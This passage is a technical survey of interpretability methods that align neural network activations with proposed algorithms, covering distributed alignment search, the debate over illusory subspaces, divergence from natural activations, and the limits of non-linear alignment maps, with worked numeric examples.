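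Language models share syntactic mechanisms across languages to varying degrees. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied four models and fifteen languages. For subject–verb agreement, they found a single direction that shifts a model from "is" towards "are" in English, then tested whether it also shifts the model from "è" towards "sono" in Italian. They did the same for the gender of pronouns and for questions such as "I know what she saw", where the object has moved.

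Directions learned for a construction in one language worked significantly better on the same construction in other languages than on unrelated words or the other two constructions. The effect was weaker between languages with less similar grammar, for all three constructions and at every position in the sentence.

Boguraev and colleagues measured odds instead of IIA. Odds measure how much a swap raises the probability of the source's word relative to the base's word. If "is" falls from 80% to 50% and "are" rises from 10% to 40%, the odds change a lot, but the model would still predict "is". Their results show that the direction influences agreement in several languages, but are weaker evidence on whether it controls agreement completely.

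### When every rival scores above chance

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, compared algorithms that differ only in the order of the arithmetic. Their question was of the form "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Write r₁ and r₂ for the numbers, and s₁ and s₂ for the sizes of the units. The first quantity is larger if

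log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂ > 0.

One algorithm converts each quantity to a common scale and then compares them, which groups the terms as (log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂). Another compares the numbers and the units separately and then adds the results, which gives (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂). Both produce the same total, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

If the base is "110 cm or 1.2 m" and the source is "3 m or 2 m", copying the source's first quantity produces a comparison of 3 m with 1.2 m, so the model should choose the first quantity. Copying the source's number difference instead gives 0.18 in base-10 logarithms, while the base's unit difference is still −2. The total is −1.82, so the model should choose the second.

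In Qwen3-4B-Base, the version with number and unit differences had the highest IIA in every layer reported, and the other models showed the same pattern. The comparison with the common-scale version is fair because both had two variables of 512 dimensions each. But the common-scale version and two other alternatives also beat the 50% expected by chance. Sasaki and colleagues took this to mean that the model represents those quantities to some extent. The algorithms' frequent agreement could also explain these scores, since a subspace that encodes one algorithm's variables can then score above chance when tested for another's.

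The researchers concluded that the models rely on rough cues, such as which number is bigger and which unit is bigger. Their best evidence that the models use rough cues comes from a separate analysis of close comparisons, in which these two cues explained 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences and the exact difference between the quantities explained 2%. The algorithm they tested with DAS adds the exact differences and always gives the correct answer. Its high score therefore supports the grouping into numbers and units, but not the claim that the model combines them only roughly.

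*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) makes a stronger case that a model can use several methods at once. Its prompts introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer who is "she", and then leave a gap for the technician's pronoun. A model could retrieve the technician's pronoun ("they"), repeat the latest pronoun ("she"), or follow a stereotype about technicians ("he").

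The researchers used Boundless DAS to look for all three methods in six models. Every method had a best IIA of at least 0.60 in every model. In Gemma-2-9B, retrieval and repetition both scored 1.00 because they gave the same answer on many of the prompts. When the researchers retrained DAS on prompts designed to separate the methods, the score for retrieval in Gemma-2-9B fell to between 0.52 and 0.60.

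Applying each subspace to the prompts designed for the others showed that repetition was distinct, while retrieval and stereotype overlapped. The researchers then modelled the pronoun probabilities of ten models as a weighted mixture of the three methods. The mixture's similarity to the models' real probabilities was between 0.92 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. This is only weak further evidence for three methods, since repetition alone scored between 0.86 and 0.99. The mixture also used swaps of whole activation vectors, so it does not test the subspaces.

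### Size of the subspaces and missing comparisons with units

These studies give very different answers to how many dimensions a variable needs, partly because the researchers chose the sizes in different ways.

| Study | Dimensions per variable | How the researchers set the size | What they compared the subspace with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | about 200–400 of 4,096 | learned during the search | random rotations, untrained model |
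| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | 8–16 of 4,096 | tried each size up to 8 or 16 | subspaces for other tasks |
| Steele and colleagues | 1–4 for full control | tried sizes from 1 to 16 | random subspaces, average difference between contexts |
| Boguraev and colleagues | 1 | fixed in advance | unrelated words, other constructions |
| Sasaki and colleagues | 512 | fixed in advance | rival algorithms |

Only the context study comes close to measuring the smallest subspace that works. In the arithmetic study, the best subspace was usually the largest one allowed, so a larger one might have done better. Alpaca's boundary checks took up hundreds of dimensions even though they have only two possible values. A handful of dimensions were enough to choose between two contexts. This difference may be due more to the search than to the variables.

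None of the five compared its subspace with an equal number of units at the same site, and the pronoun study compared subspaces only with one another. Their results therefore show that a subspace carries a variable, but they don't rule out that a well-chosen set of units would too. The ablation of 28 neurons in Llama is the closest to a unit-level test. Its result favored units, but it measured how much the model needs those neurons, not whether swapping them transfers a sum. For the single directions in the syntax study, researchers could easily do a partial check by seeing whether the learned direction puts most of its weight on one or two units.

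### Sorting inputs by whether an alignment holds

An IIA of 80% can have several causes. If chance is 50%, a subspace that controls the answer on 60% of inputs and doesn't affect the rest scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. A noisy copy of the variable on every input could score the same, and so could a good alignment in a model that often gets the task wrong. Task errors explain little of Alpaca's shortfall, though, because restricting the test to prompts it answered correctly raised its IIA only from 0.86 to 0.88. IIA also depends on the site, and Alpaca's scores fell sharply a few positions after their peak.

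Li and colleagues proposed a way to tell some of these cases apart. Their method keeps only inputs that the model answers correctly and tests swaps between pairs of them. It links two inputs if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions, then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This last step guards against chance findings, because a search through enough pairs will turn up some groups that fit well by luck.

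In their logic task, the method had shown that a subspace with an IIA of 78% for "(A and B) or C" tracked only C. The researchers then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the process. DAS found an almost perfect match for "A and B" at one site. At an earlier site, it found a partial match, which the sorting traced to A. These results supported the order of steps in the original formula over that of an equivalent one, "(A or C) and (B or C)".

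They also applied the method to Gemma-2-2B. The prompt listed ten people, each filling a container with a drink, and ended with a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the right entry in the list and uses it to look up the answer. The researchers swapped whole activation vectors instead of using DAS. Only 24% of pairs had a link. The hypothesis worked for the first three entries and the last one, but failed for the six in between. Sorting new inputs by that rule gave an IIA of 90% within the group where the hypothesis was expected to work. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%.

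The third case examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents the languages spoken in cities. A version of DAS also designed to preserve a city's other attributes had an IIA of only 14.3%. Sorting produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues concluded that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

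The 98% is weak support for even that limited role. If English is the language of both the base and source cities, copying the language should leave the answer as English, so a swap that does nothing passes the test. The same problem affects the second group in the logic task, where "A and B" is always true and the answer is therefore always true. The entries in Gemma's list are better evidence, because swaps between different positions should change the answer. Reporting the score of a do-nothing swap for each group would help distinguish successful alignments from cases where the answer didn't need to change.

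## Control experiments on whether the network uses the aligned subspace

A swap that does nothing can pass a test if the answer did not need to change. A subtler problem is that a swap can change the answer as the algorithm predicts, but through a route the network does not use on ordinary inputs. DAS selects whichever rotation produces the predicted outputs, so it could find such a route and score well.

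### Untrained networks

Geiger and colleagues tested how well DAS could align the algorithm with networks that had random weights and solved the equality task at chance (50%). They searched for rotations that would make these networks follow the algorithm under intervention. Each of the four objects was a vector of four numbers, so the input always had 16 dimensions. The researchers varied only the width of the hidden layer.

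DAS could not raise the IIA at all in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. The researchers had expected this, because a wider layer contains more random structure for DAS to search through. A wider layer also gives the rotation more free parameters, about 1.3 million for 1,600 units.

Geiger and colleagues concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behavior from random structure. The small networks, which are the relevant comparison for the 16- and 32-unit networks in the main equality experiment, support this conclusion. The wide networks give reason for caution because a large enough search found directions that partly controlled the output. This risk grows with more flexible alignments, and a theorem shows that almost any network can match any algorithm if the change of coordinates is unrestricted.

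### A swap that works through an unused route

Trained networks can also give misleading results, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their simplest example has one input, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals *x*, which reaches it through h₃. The first unit also copies *x*, but it has no connection to the output. Makelov and colleagues call it "causally disconnected". The second unit is connected to the output but is always 0, so they call it "dormant".

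Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden states are then (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a successful swap of *x* should change the output from 1 to 5. Copying h₃ from the source does this. Copying h₁ has no effect because the output does not depend on it, and copying h₂ has no effect because it is 0 in both states.

Now copy the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction midway between h₁ and h₂. The source differs from the base by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. For any base *x* and source *x′*, the new state is

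((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′.

This swap works for every pair of inputs, even though h₃ keeps its value from the base. The value of h₁ differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to h₂, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues proved that an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction has the strongest effect. If the direction lies at an angle α from h₁ towards h₂, the swap changes h₂ by cos α sin α times the difference in h₁. This factor is largest at 45°, where it equals ½.

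DAS scores h₃ and this mixture equally, because both give the predicted output every time. Any direction (*a*, *b*, *c*) of length 1 also gives that output if (a + c)(2b + c) = 1, and infinitely many directions meet this condition.

Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. The nullspace of the output weights, which is the set of directions that those weights map to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. Activity in the nullspace can vary with the input without affecting anything else. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most blocks between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even blocks that play no part in the task.

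### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had worked out much of how it does this. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use the signal to choose a name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

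The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in that block's hidden layer and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Each swap was between two sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap would make the model choose the repeated name.

They measured IIA and how much the swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the correct name and the repeated name. A reduction of 100% closes the gap, and a larger reduction makes the model prefer the repeated name.

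| What the researchers copied | Reduction in the gap | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Block: whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Block: learned direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

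In the block, the learned direction closed nearly half the gap, but copying the whole hidden layer slightly widened it. Removing the direction's nullspace part, which has no effect on its own, also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The three-unit example would lead one to expect this.

The direction in the residual stream did not depend on its nullspace part in this way. No direction there is irrelevant to every later component, so the researchers removed the part that does not affect three of the main name-choosing heads. They also calculated, without using DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

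The strongest control used a block with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as the real block's. The researchers trained DAS on the random block's hidden layer and added the change caused by each swap to the real block's output. They found a direction that reduced the gap even more than the original direction did. Such an effect therefore depends on the block's position in the network and does not require the block to have learned anything about names.

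Makelov and colleagues also studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They could, for instance, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by copying one direction from a prompt about the Colosseum. The effect disappeared when they removed the nullspace part of the direction, and copying the block's whole hidden layer had a negligible effect.

They connected this result to ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing a block's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, they found interventions on single directions that closely matched ROME's edits. They scored each intervention by

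(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, scores 0.5. Without the nullspace part, every score was below 0.001. This offers an explanation for an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model keeps a fact.

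### The reply from the developers of DAS

All five developers of DAS co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that such swaps occur but rejected the word "illusion" and thought the evidence from real models was weak.

They argued that an IIA of 4.2% is a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 completes about 92% of the sentences correctly. Their own experiments gave similar results, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block's hidden layer. They also warned that closing the gap between two scores doesn't necessarily change the model's behavior. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, about half the gap has closed, but the model still gives the same answer.

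The warning is correct, but the change in the GPT-2 experiment was much larger. The model initially favored the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and closing 46.7% of that gap in log odds leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argued that this matters because several components usually contribute to one signal, and three with this much influence would together reverse the answer. Still, nobody who judged alignments by IIA would have reported an IIA of 4.2% as a success. The experiment shows that DAS can find a direction that works through an unused route, but not that such a direction can produce a high IIA in a real language model.

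Wu and colleagues also criticized the factual-recall experiment for training each direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. The direction only had to make the model return the source's answer, so it might not work for any other fact. This objection is convincing for DAS but less so for the ROME result, because ROME is designed to change one fact at a time.

The disagreement about the word "illusion" is harder to settle. Since 2h₂ = (h₂ + h₁) + (h₂ − h₁), the output of the three-unit network is also

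(h₂ + h₁) + (h₂ − h₁) + h₃ = x − x + x.

Copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes only the first term, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and copying h₃ changes only the last, giving 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Wu and colleagues regard both as legitimate ways to match the network to an algorithm that outputs its input unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues considered whether real blocks contain two signals that normally cancel. They thought this unlikely because nearly every block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair, and because a block with random weights gave the same result.

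Both sides agree about what the swap does to the output, but they disagree about whether a route whose contribution normally cancels is part of how the network works. Either description of the three-unit network is adequate for predicting the effects of interventions. But the random-weight result is a serious problem for the claim that a trained block represents the order of names, and the reply does not discuss it.

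### The same question about single units

Wu and colleagues argued that swapping whole units is no safer, because the nullspace test would reject even h₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries *x*. The nullspace of the output weights (0, 2, 1) includes the direction (0, −1, 2), along which changes in h₂ and h₃ cancel. Removing the nullspace part of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they copied along this vector, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8, so 20% of the original effect remained.

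This figure results from a scaling error. The swap formula requires a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect and gives an output of 5, so the claim in the reply that rescaling would increase the loss is wrong. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect after the same treatment. The network is too small for the test because its output depends on only one combination of units, so removing the nullspace part of any direction leaves either that combination or nothing.

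Their broader point about units is still right, and Makelov and colleagues provide a better argument for it. They rotated the hidden layer to get a different network with the same outputs:

k = (0.71x, −1.22x, 0)

output = 1.41k₁ + 1.73k₃.

Here k₁ is a single unit that carries *x* to the output, but it corresponds to the suspect direction in the original network. The original h₃ is now a mixture of k₂, which is disconnected, and k₃, which is dormant. In a linear network like this one, the choice of unit axes alone determines which direction looks like an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and for real models they rely on the boundaries between components that seem to do different kinds of work, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

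Swapping a single unit can also expose a signal that normally cancels. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the network's answer depends on the sign of

h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, the same as the source. A researcher might conclude that h₂ determines the answer, although on natural inputs its effect always cancels with that of h₁. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the example shows that working with units does not remove the problem.

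### Activations outside the natural range

The state (1, 3, 1, 1) could never occur naturally, because h₁ and h₂ differ. Grant and colleagues call this problem divergence and studied it for a range of interventions. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first unit from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that the only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) that avoid this problem are boxes aligned with the unit axes.

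To measure divergence, they compared the activation vectors produced by an intervention with the natural vectors it was meant to imitate. For a DAS swap, the natural vectors came from inputs that had the intended variable values. Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For example, if the natural values are 0 and 2 and the intervention produces 1 and 3, the distance is 1.

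The distance was greater than between two sets of natural vectors for all three methods they tested:

- Boundless DAS on the price-range task
- adding the average difference between two conditions to Llama 3 8B's activations
- replacing Llama's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

The methods' conclusions may all still be right, because divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, it might lie in the nullspace of the next layer's weights, or change the size of a number when only its sign matters. Whether it is harmless also depends on the claim. A change in the nullspace cannot affect a layer's total output, but it can mislead someone studying what each unit contributes to that total.

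Divergence is harmful when it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a network that assigns an input to class A if any of three rectified units is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. When they added the average difference between the classes to an input from class B, the network changed its answer to A, but only because the third unit became active. The expected answer was therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A. In a larger version of the network, the same intervention could also produce a third answer, C, in contexts where natural inputs would not.

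Their proposed remedy adds a penalty to the DAS loss:

Total loss = DAS loss + ε × ½[‖h\* − t‖² − cos(h\*, t)].

Here h\* is the vector after the swap, *t* is the average of natural vectors with the variable values that the swap should produce, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. On the price-range task, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA.

The researchers also tested a version that applied the penalty only to the aligned subspaces, without the ordinary DAS loss. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. This version also generalized better when they learned the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new group.

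The three-unit network shows what the penalty favors. The natural target is (5, 0, 5) when the base is 1 and the source is 5.

| Direction copied | State after the swap | Output | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 4.0 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 4.9 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The best choice is the direction along which the hidden state naturally varies, which includes the disconnected unit h₁. The penalty can therefore help keep a swap realistic, but it doesn't isolate the part of the activity that affects the output. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which Grant and colleagues had to generate specially for the price-range task. They caution that reducing divergence lowers but doesn't eliminate the risk of hidden pathways.

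### Checks on a learned alignment

Researchers now use several checks, each of which addresses a different way for an alignment to mislead.

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with random subspaces of the same size | any subspace of that size would work as well | a learned direction that uses a dormant route |
| Repeat the search on random weights | the search can produce the effect without anything the network learned | a wrong label for a real variable |
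| Test on held-out inputs | the alignment fits only its training examples | a dormant route that works for every input |
| Transfer the subspace to another task | the subspace is specific to one prompt format or set of answers | a dormant route driven by a feature common to both tasks |
| Look for a double dissociation | the subspace changes every related behavior at once | dormant routes that are specific to each behavior |
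| Remove the nullspace part | the effect depends on activity that later layers ignore | signals that cancel elsewhere in the network |

A fair comparison needs many random directions and should include the spread of their effects. When Steele and colleagues added random vectors of equal size to a model's activations, the share of answers that changed ranged from 2% to 57% across three draws.

Held-out inputs are most informative when they differ from the training examples in ways that could reveal an accidental match. In the Alpaca study, for instance, new prompts revealed the accidental alignments. But the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block closed nearly half the gap on names and templates absent from the DAS training data, so even a demanding held-out test needs to be combined with other controls.

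A double dissociation requires two subspaces and two behaviors, where intervening on each subspace changes a different behavior and leaves the other unchanged. Changing a reported color without changing a decision based on that color is not enough, because the decision might be harder to change. Finding a second subspace that changes the decision but not the report rules out that explanation.

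## Mathematical limits on what an alignment proves

Random subspaces, new inputs and double dissociations all help to expose a rotation that produces the right outputs by accident. But the definition of causal abstraction requires only some map between the network's states and the algorithm's, which doesn't have to be a rotation. A researcher who suspects that a network stores a variable in a curved or scrambled form might reasonably try a more flexible map.

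In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel allowed any invertible function, meaning any change of coordinates that can be undone exactly, in place of the rotation used in distributed alignment search. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, however the network solves it.

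### The assumptions

Write φ for the function that replaces the rotation, and φ⁻¹ for the function that undoes it. The intervention otherwise works as in DAS. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends, as all finite texts do
- different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer
- at every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it
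- the network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision. A language model can fail the third condition if its final layer is so narrow that some words can never be its top choice, but this seems to be rare in practice.

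### How the proof works

The two-unit AND network shows the idea. Its hidden layer carries *p* and *q* in rotated form, and it answers "true" if

o = 1.28*p* + 0.60*q* − 1.8

is above 0. Now propose a different algorithm, which first checks whether *p* and *q* are equal and then outputs "true" if they are equal and *p* is true. This algorithm always gives the right answer, but the network does not use it.

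Interventions with rotations can reveal this. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, copying the equality variable should make the output "true", because the source's statements are equal and the base's *p* is true. But copying a single direction can raise o to −0.45 at most, and copying the whole layer gives −1.80, so the network outputs "false" whatever the rotation.

An unrestricted φ passes the same test:

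1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Let φ send each input's activation vector to its number written twice, so that (1, 0) becomes (2, 2).
2. Assign the first coordinate to the equality variable. A look-up table can translate it, with 1 and 4 meaning "equal" and 2 and 3 meaning "different".
3. Copy the first coordinate from the source, (1, 1), to the base, (2, 2). The result is (1, 2). No input produces this pair, because the two coordinates of a natural state always match. The researcher is therefore still free to decide which activation vector (1, 2) stands for.
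4. Work out the algorithm's answer from the two numbers. Here it is "true", so let φ⁻¹ send (1, 2) to any unused activation vector that makes the network answer "true", such as h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, which gives o = 1.2.
5. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs. Two more need a vector that leads to "true", and nine need one that leads to "false".

All 16 swaps now match the algorithm. In the four where base and source are the same input, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel, and the answer is right because the network solves the task. The general proof assigns every input its own real number, which is possible because there are more real numbers than items on any list. It repeats the construction layer by layer.

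The network contributes very little to this alignment. Step 4 writes the algorithm's answers into the map, and the later layers only need to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

A rotation rules out step 4. Once DAS has chosen a subspace, the formula h\* = h(b) + U Uᵀ[h(s) − h(b)] determines the result of every swap, so the researcher cannot choose a convenient result for each pair of inputs.

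### Flexible maps in practice

The proof shows that a suitable φ exists, but gradient descent might not find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as φ. Each step of the network can be reversed exactly, and adding layers or units makes it more flexible.

On the equality task, the most flexible alignment map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% on a network with random weights. As training progressed, the IIA of simpler maps gradually caught up.

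In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one each network used. The input was three pairs of objects, and the answer was "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair matched. One algorithm for this task checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then outputs "true" if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then outputs "true" only if both checks succeed. The researchers assigned the result of each check in the chosen algorithm to particular units in the second layer, then trained the weights until swapping those units' values had the effects expected from that algorithm.

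With rotations, the algorithm that a network was known to have learned scored almost perfectly at that layer, while its rival scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With the reversible network as φ, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so only the rotations could identify the learned algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. They used the same task that Makelov and colleagues had used with GPT-2, in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. The algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. The flexible map reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the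 task.

IIA can exceed a model's own accuracy. The proof shows that when base and source differ, φ can map the mixed state anywhere, so the model's normal answers affect IIA only when the intervention leaves the state unchanged.

The largest of these models began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start.

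Testing on new names revealed the false alignments. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the flexible map failed on the random-weight model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. This safeguard is useful but incomplete. In the equality task, the test objects were new random vectors, and the flexible map still exceeded 80% on an untrained network. The map had probably learned a general way to compare objects, which is part of the computation the network was supposed to do.

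Flexible maps also have practical limits. For the algorithm that copies the first object, the reversible network could not exceed 0.55 even on its 1.28 million training examples. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it reached 0.99 on them. The map could apparently memorize a small set but lacked the capacity to build the enormous look-up table that the proof describes.

### Linearity as an assumption

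Restricting DAS to rotations makes it possible for an alignment to fail, so a successful one is informative. But the restriction also assumes that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" is named for the resulting trade-off. DAS can miss a variable that a network encodes in some other way, but if researchers allow more flexible maps, they learn less from a success.

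One reason to expect linear codes is that each layer takes weighted sums of its input, so a variable that lies along a direction is immediately available to the next layer. But networks also apply nonlinear functions, so they can decode more complicated codes over several steps. Sutter and colleagues see no reason in principle why all information must be encoded linearly.

A high IIA for a rotation on new inputs is evidence that a particular variable has a linear code. A low IIA is much weaker evidence against one, because it can have many other causes. After the Pythia results, the researchers leaned toward linear codes for the name task, but they could not justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can supply some of the answer.

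Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older debate about probes. A sufficiently complex probe can learn to compute a property itself, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Researchers proposed controls for memorization and measures of the trade-off between complexity and accuracy, but never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues recommend using rotations if there is reason to expect linear codes, and otherwise weighing accuracy against the map's complexity.

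### Codes that depend on magnitude

Some networks use codes that no rotation can separate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Róbert Csordás and colleagues, including DAS developers Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, trained GRUs to read a sequence of symbols and repeat it. The researchers had expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, but in the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, positions differed in magnitude rather than direction. They called these layered codes "onion representations".

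Suppose a network stores the digits 7, 2, 5 as the single number 0.725, so that each digit's position determines its scale. Later steps can read off the first digit, subtract it, multiply by ten and repeat. If the source sequence is 1, 9, 4, stored as 0.194, copying only its second digit should give 0.795. But a single number has only one direction, and copying along it replaces all three digits, giving 0.194. A map that splits the number into its digits would make the swap easy, but that map is not linear. Networks with more units have more directions, but in an onion code any direction still mixes several layers.

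DAS would fail on such a network even though the network stores every symbol. This is a counterexample to the claim that all representations are linear, but it is weaker evidence that large models have the same problem. The networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although Csordás and colleagues found these subspaces were also compatible with an onion-like mechanism. Extra units may make linear codes easier to learn, which would fit the finding that wider GRUs matched the counting program better.

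DAS can handle some codes that researchers describe as nonlinear. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but the circle can lie in a plane, and DAS can copy the whole plane. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites a clarification by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn that a linear representation may have several dimensions, as long as it behaves linearly when a network adds or scales it. DAS has difficulty when two variables share the same directions and differ only in scale or in some other nonlinear way.

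### Many perfect alignments in one small network

Limiting the map does not guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

They began with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logical steps. For each, they tried every way of assigning the steps to sets of units and measured IIA. After removing redundant assignments, they found 159 with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

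They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits that could compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then labelled the units in each circuit with logical operations that matched their activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Units per hidden layer | Median perfect alignments | Median circuit interpretations |
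|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Part of the reason is that XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so two algorithms have few opportunities to predict different outputs. Some of the alternatives may also be harmless. For instance, if one layer passes a value to the next, a researcher could copy it successfully at either layer. Méloux and colleagues still count different locations as conflicting explanations because they imply different causal paths through the network.

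Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A language model uses its units for far more tasks, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

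Méloux and colleagues suggest that multiple explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Finding out which steps a network actually takes requires stricter criteria, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different account.

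### Linear maps that connect unrelated features

Linear maps can also produce false alignments. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which these maps find "parasite features", which connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one task, an alignment made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A small example shows how axes that are not at right angles make this possible. Suppose a state has two coordinates, gender and number, each −1 or +1, with −1 meaning singular. A general linear map can read a value along one direction, *w*, and write it along another, *d*, provided that their dot product is 1. The swap is then

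h\* = h(b) + d (w · [h(s) − h(b)]).

Let *w* = (1, 1) and *d* = (0, 1). The base (−1, −1) and the source (1, −1) differ in gender but are both singular. The dot product of *w* with their difference, (2, 0), is 2, so the new state is (−1, 1). The swap has used a difference in gender to change the sentence from singular to plural.

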